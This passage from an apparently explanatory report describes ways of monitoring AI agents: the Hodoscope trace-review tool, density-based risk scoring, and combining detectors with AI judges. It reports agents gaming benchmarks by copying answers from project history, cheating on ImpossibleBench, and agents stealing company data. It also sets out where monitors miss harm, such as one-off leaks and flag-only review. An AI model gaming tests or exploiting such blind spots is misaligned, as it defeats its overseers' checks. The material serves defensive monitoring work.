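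Hugging Face's detection didn't prevent data theft. The agents began reading the company's files early on a Saturday, and the company shut them out on the Monday. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches someone within minutes, any day of the week.

### Comparing groups of agents with Hodoscope

If a behaviour is common within one group of agents, it may still be rare in another. Hodoscope, the review tool that Zhong and colleagues described in April 2026, uses this difference to decide which actions a person should read first. The groups can be different models on the same test, or the same model on different tests. Hodoscope works on stored traces in five steps:

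1. **Summarise.** A language model describes each action in about ten words and its likely purpose in another ten. It leaves out project-specific names, so searches for a function in two different projects get nearly the same summary.
2. **Embed.** A second model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers.
3. **Map.** An algorithm called t-SNE places the actions on a flat map, with similar ones close together.
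4. **Compare.** The program estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map, then subtracts the average density of the other groups.
5. **Rank.** It lists actions from the areas where the chosen group stands out most, and spreads its choices across the map.

For K groups, the difference at a point p is

Δ(p) = density of the chosen group at p − (sum of the other groups' densities at p) / (K − 1)

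Suppose the chosen group's density in one area is 0.30 and the others average 0.02. The difference, Δ, is 0.28, so these actions rank high even though the chosen group does them often. In an area of routine file reads, with densities of 0.40 and 0.41, Δ is −0.01. To rank actions, the program converts Δ into a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the distance to the nearest action already on the list. Multiplying by the distance keeps the list from filling with near-copies.

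Commit0 is a benchmark in which an agent must rewrite code that has been removed from a software library. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on it and found a cluster of actions unique to MiniMax-M2.5. The model was searching the project's history for the original code and copying it. Nobody had previously reported that the history still contained this code. About 17% of the model's 940 actions exploited the history, so a detector trained only on that model's traces would probably have classified them as normal.

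The benchmark's maintainers then removed the history and tested five affected models again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds. The other four models' scores each fell by about 12.5 percentage points. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests a test of 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 solved five fewer tasks and the others solved two fewer each. Chance could explain part of a two-task drop.

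**Reviewer effort.** Zhong and colleagues also measured how many actions a person would need to read before reaching a confirmed problem. Besides Commit0, they used ImpossibleBench, where an agent can pass only by cheating, and SWE-bench runs in which the model iQuest-Coder could look up answers in the project's history. The three sets contain over 63,000 actions. The table gives averages over ten runs.

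| Order of review | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without the comparison between groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Outliers from the other groups' clusters | 4 | 20 | 87 |
| Random order | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope reduced the amount a reviewer had to read by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random order. Comparing groups made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench, where cheating made up 1.1% of the actions. On the other two benchmarks, reading the group's most common actions first worked almost as well. Ranking by outliers did worse than random order on SWE-bench, even though the researchers used the correct answers to tune it. An outlier score doesn't distinguish a one-off oddity from a habit shared by the whole group.

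These counts apply only if the reviewer already knows which group to examine. On Commit0, a reviewer who doesn't suspect a particular model might have to read the top action from each of the 15 models. Most of the highly ranked actions are also harmless. The first 20 contained an average of 5.6 confirmed problems on Commit0 and 1.2 on ImpossibleBench, although the rules for confirming a problem were strict and may have missed some.

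Hodoscope helps people review stored traces. It can't serve as a real-time alarm because it needs a full set of actions to draw the map, and processing about 12,000 actions cost $35. It also works poorly when every group misbehaves in the same way, or when a problem occurs in only one or two traces. For example, the document agent's single leaked email might never form a visible cluster. In the July incident, comparing 8 July with 11 July might have exposed the shift towards Hugging Face, but comparing the two models might not have, since both took part.

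### When common behaviour predicts risk

Wang (2026), in *From Risk Scoring to Risk Allocation*, argues that in crowded systems, common states are the dangerous ones. The idea comes from finance. If many funds hold the same investments, one shock can make them all sell at once, as happened in August 2007. Wang proposes that the probability of risk in a state, P(risk | x), rises in proportion to how common that state is, P(x). By Bayes' rule, P(x | risk) would then be proportional to P(x)², so the states that come before a crash would be concentrated among common states even more than ordinary states are.

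Wang fitted a density model to market data up to 2021 and tested it on 523 trading days from 2024 to 2026. The task was to identify days followed by a sharp fall in the market within 5, 10 or 20 days. The table gives the AUROC.

| Score | 5 days | 10 days | 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density, with common days ranked as risky | 0.941 | 0.943 | 0.961 |
| Isolation forest, with unusual days ranked as risky | 0.390 | 0.306 | 0.412 |
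| Best of five anomaly detectors | 0.802 | 0.715 | 0.606 |

The isolation forest did worse than guessing, but the evidence is weak. Only 4, 9 and 24 days counted as positive at the three horizons, and neighbouring days can all come before the same fall, so the four in the first column may represent a single event. Reversing the isolation forest's ranking would give AUROCs of only 0.59 to 0.69, so the direction of the ranking doesn't fully explain the density model's success.

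The test also didn't measure crowding directly. The model used returns, interest rates and similar figures, so a high density means the market looked typical that day, not that traders held the same positions. Wang's other tests, on road traffic and a computer game, checked whether a selection method chose varied cases, not whether density predicted harm.

These results therefore don't justify reversing the document agent's detector. A reversed detector would flag the agent's most routine work. The mechanism may still apply to AI agents, because copies of one model can share a weakness. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents in the July attack ran on a single OpenAI model. A company with many agents could count how many start doing the same new thing within an hour, and raise an alert when that number jumps.

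The highest-scoring alerts can also be near-duplicates. In the traffic data, the top eight cases were nearly identical moments at one busy junction. Wang's selection method reduces this repetition by subtracting a penalty for similarity between the chosen cases. The same rule would help a reviewer who can read only ten alerts a day.

### Directing attention instead of judging harm

Defenders of anomaly detection reply that a detector only has to draw attention to unusual behaviour, since a person or another monitor can then judge whether it is harmful. Zhong and colleagues deliberately leave that judgement to the reviewer. Feng and colleagues accept that some anomalies are harmless, and argue that extra false alarms may be worth it to catch a catastrophic failure. Hugging Face's experience also supports the reply, since its system used a language model to separate real signals from the daily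 noise.

How well a detector and an AI judge work together depends on how they are connected. Suppose the detector catches 60% of leaks, the judge catches 80% of the leaks it reviews, and their mistakes are independent. If the judge reviews only what the detector flags, as in two-stage review, together they catch 48%. If either can raise an alert, they catch 92%, but the judge has to review everything and the false alarms from both add up.

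The difference between judging only flagged sessions and judging every session is greatest for harm that looks ordinary. If the detector flags such harm only 1% of the time, a judge that reviews only flagged sessions catches less than 1% of it, while a judge that reviews every session catches 80%. A compromise that requires fewer reviews is to send the judge a random sample as well as the flagged sessions. If 5% of the document agent's sessions were sampled, a leak that recurs in one session a day would have about a 71% chance of being caught within a month, and a leak that happens only once would have a 4% chance.

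Findings from a review tool can also improve a judge, though not always. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating found with Hodoscope to the instructions of four AI judges. The AUROC of the weakest judge, GPT-4o-mini, rose from 0.619 to 0.684. But the strongest, GPT-5.4-mini, went from catching 86% of cheating to 58% at a false positive rate of 5%, possibly because the examples drew its attention away from other kinds. A company that gives its judge new examples should therefore test it again on old cases before relying on it.
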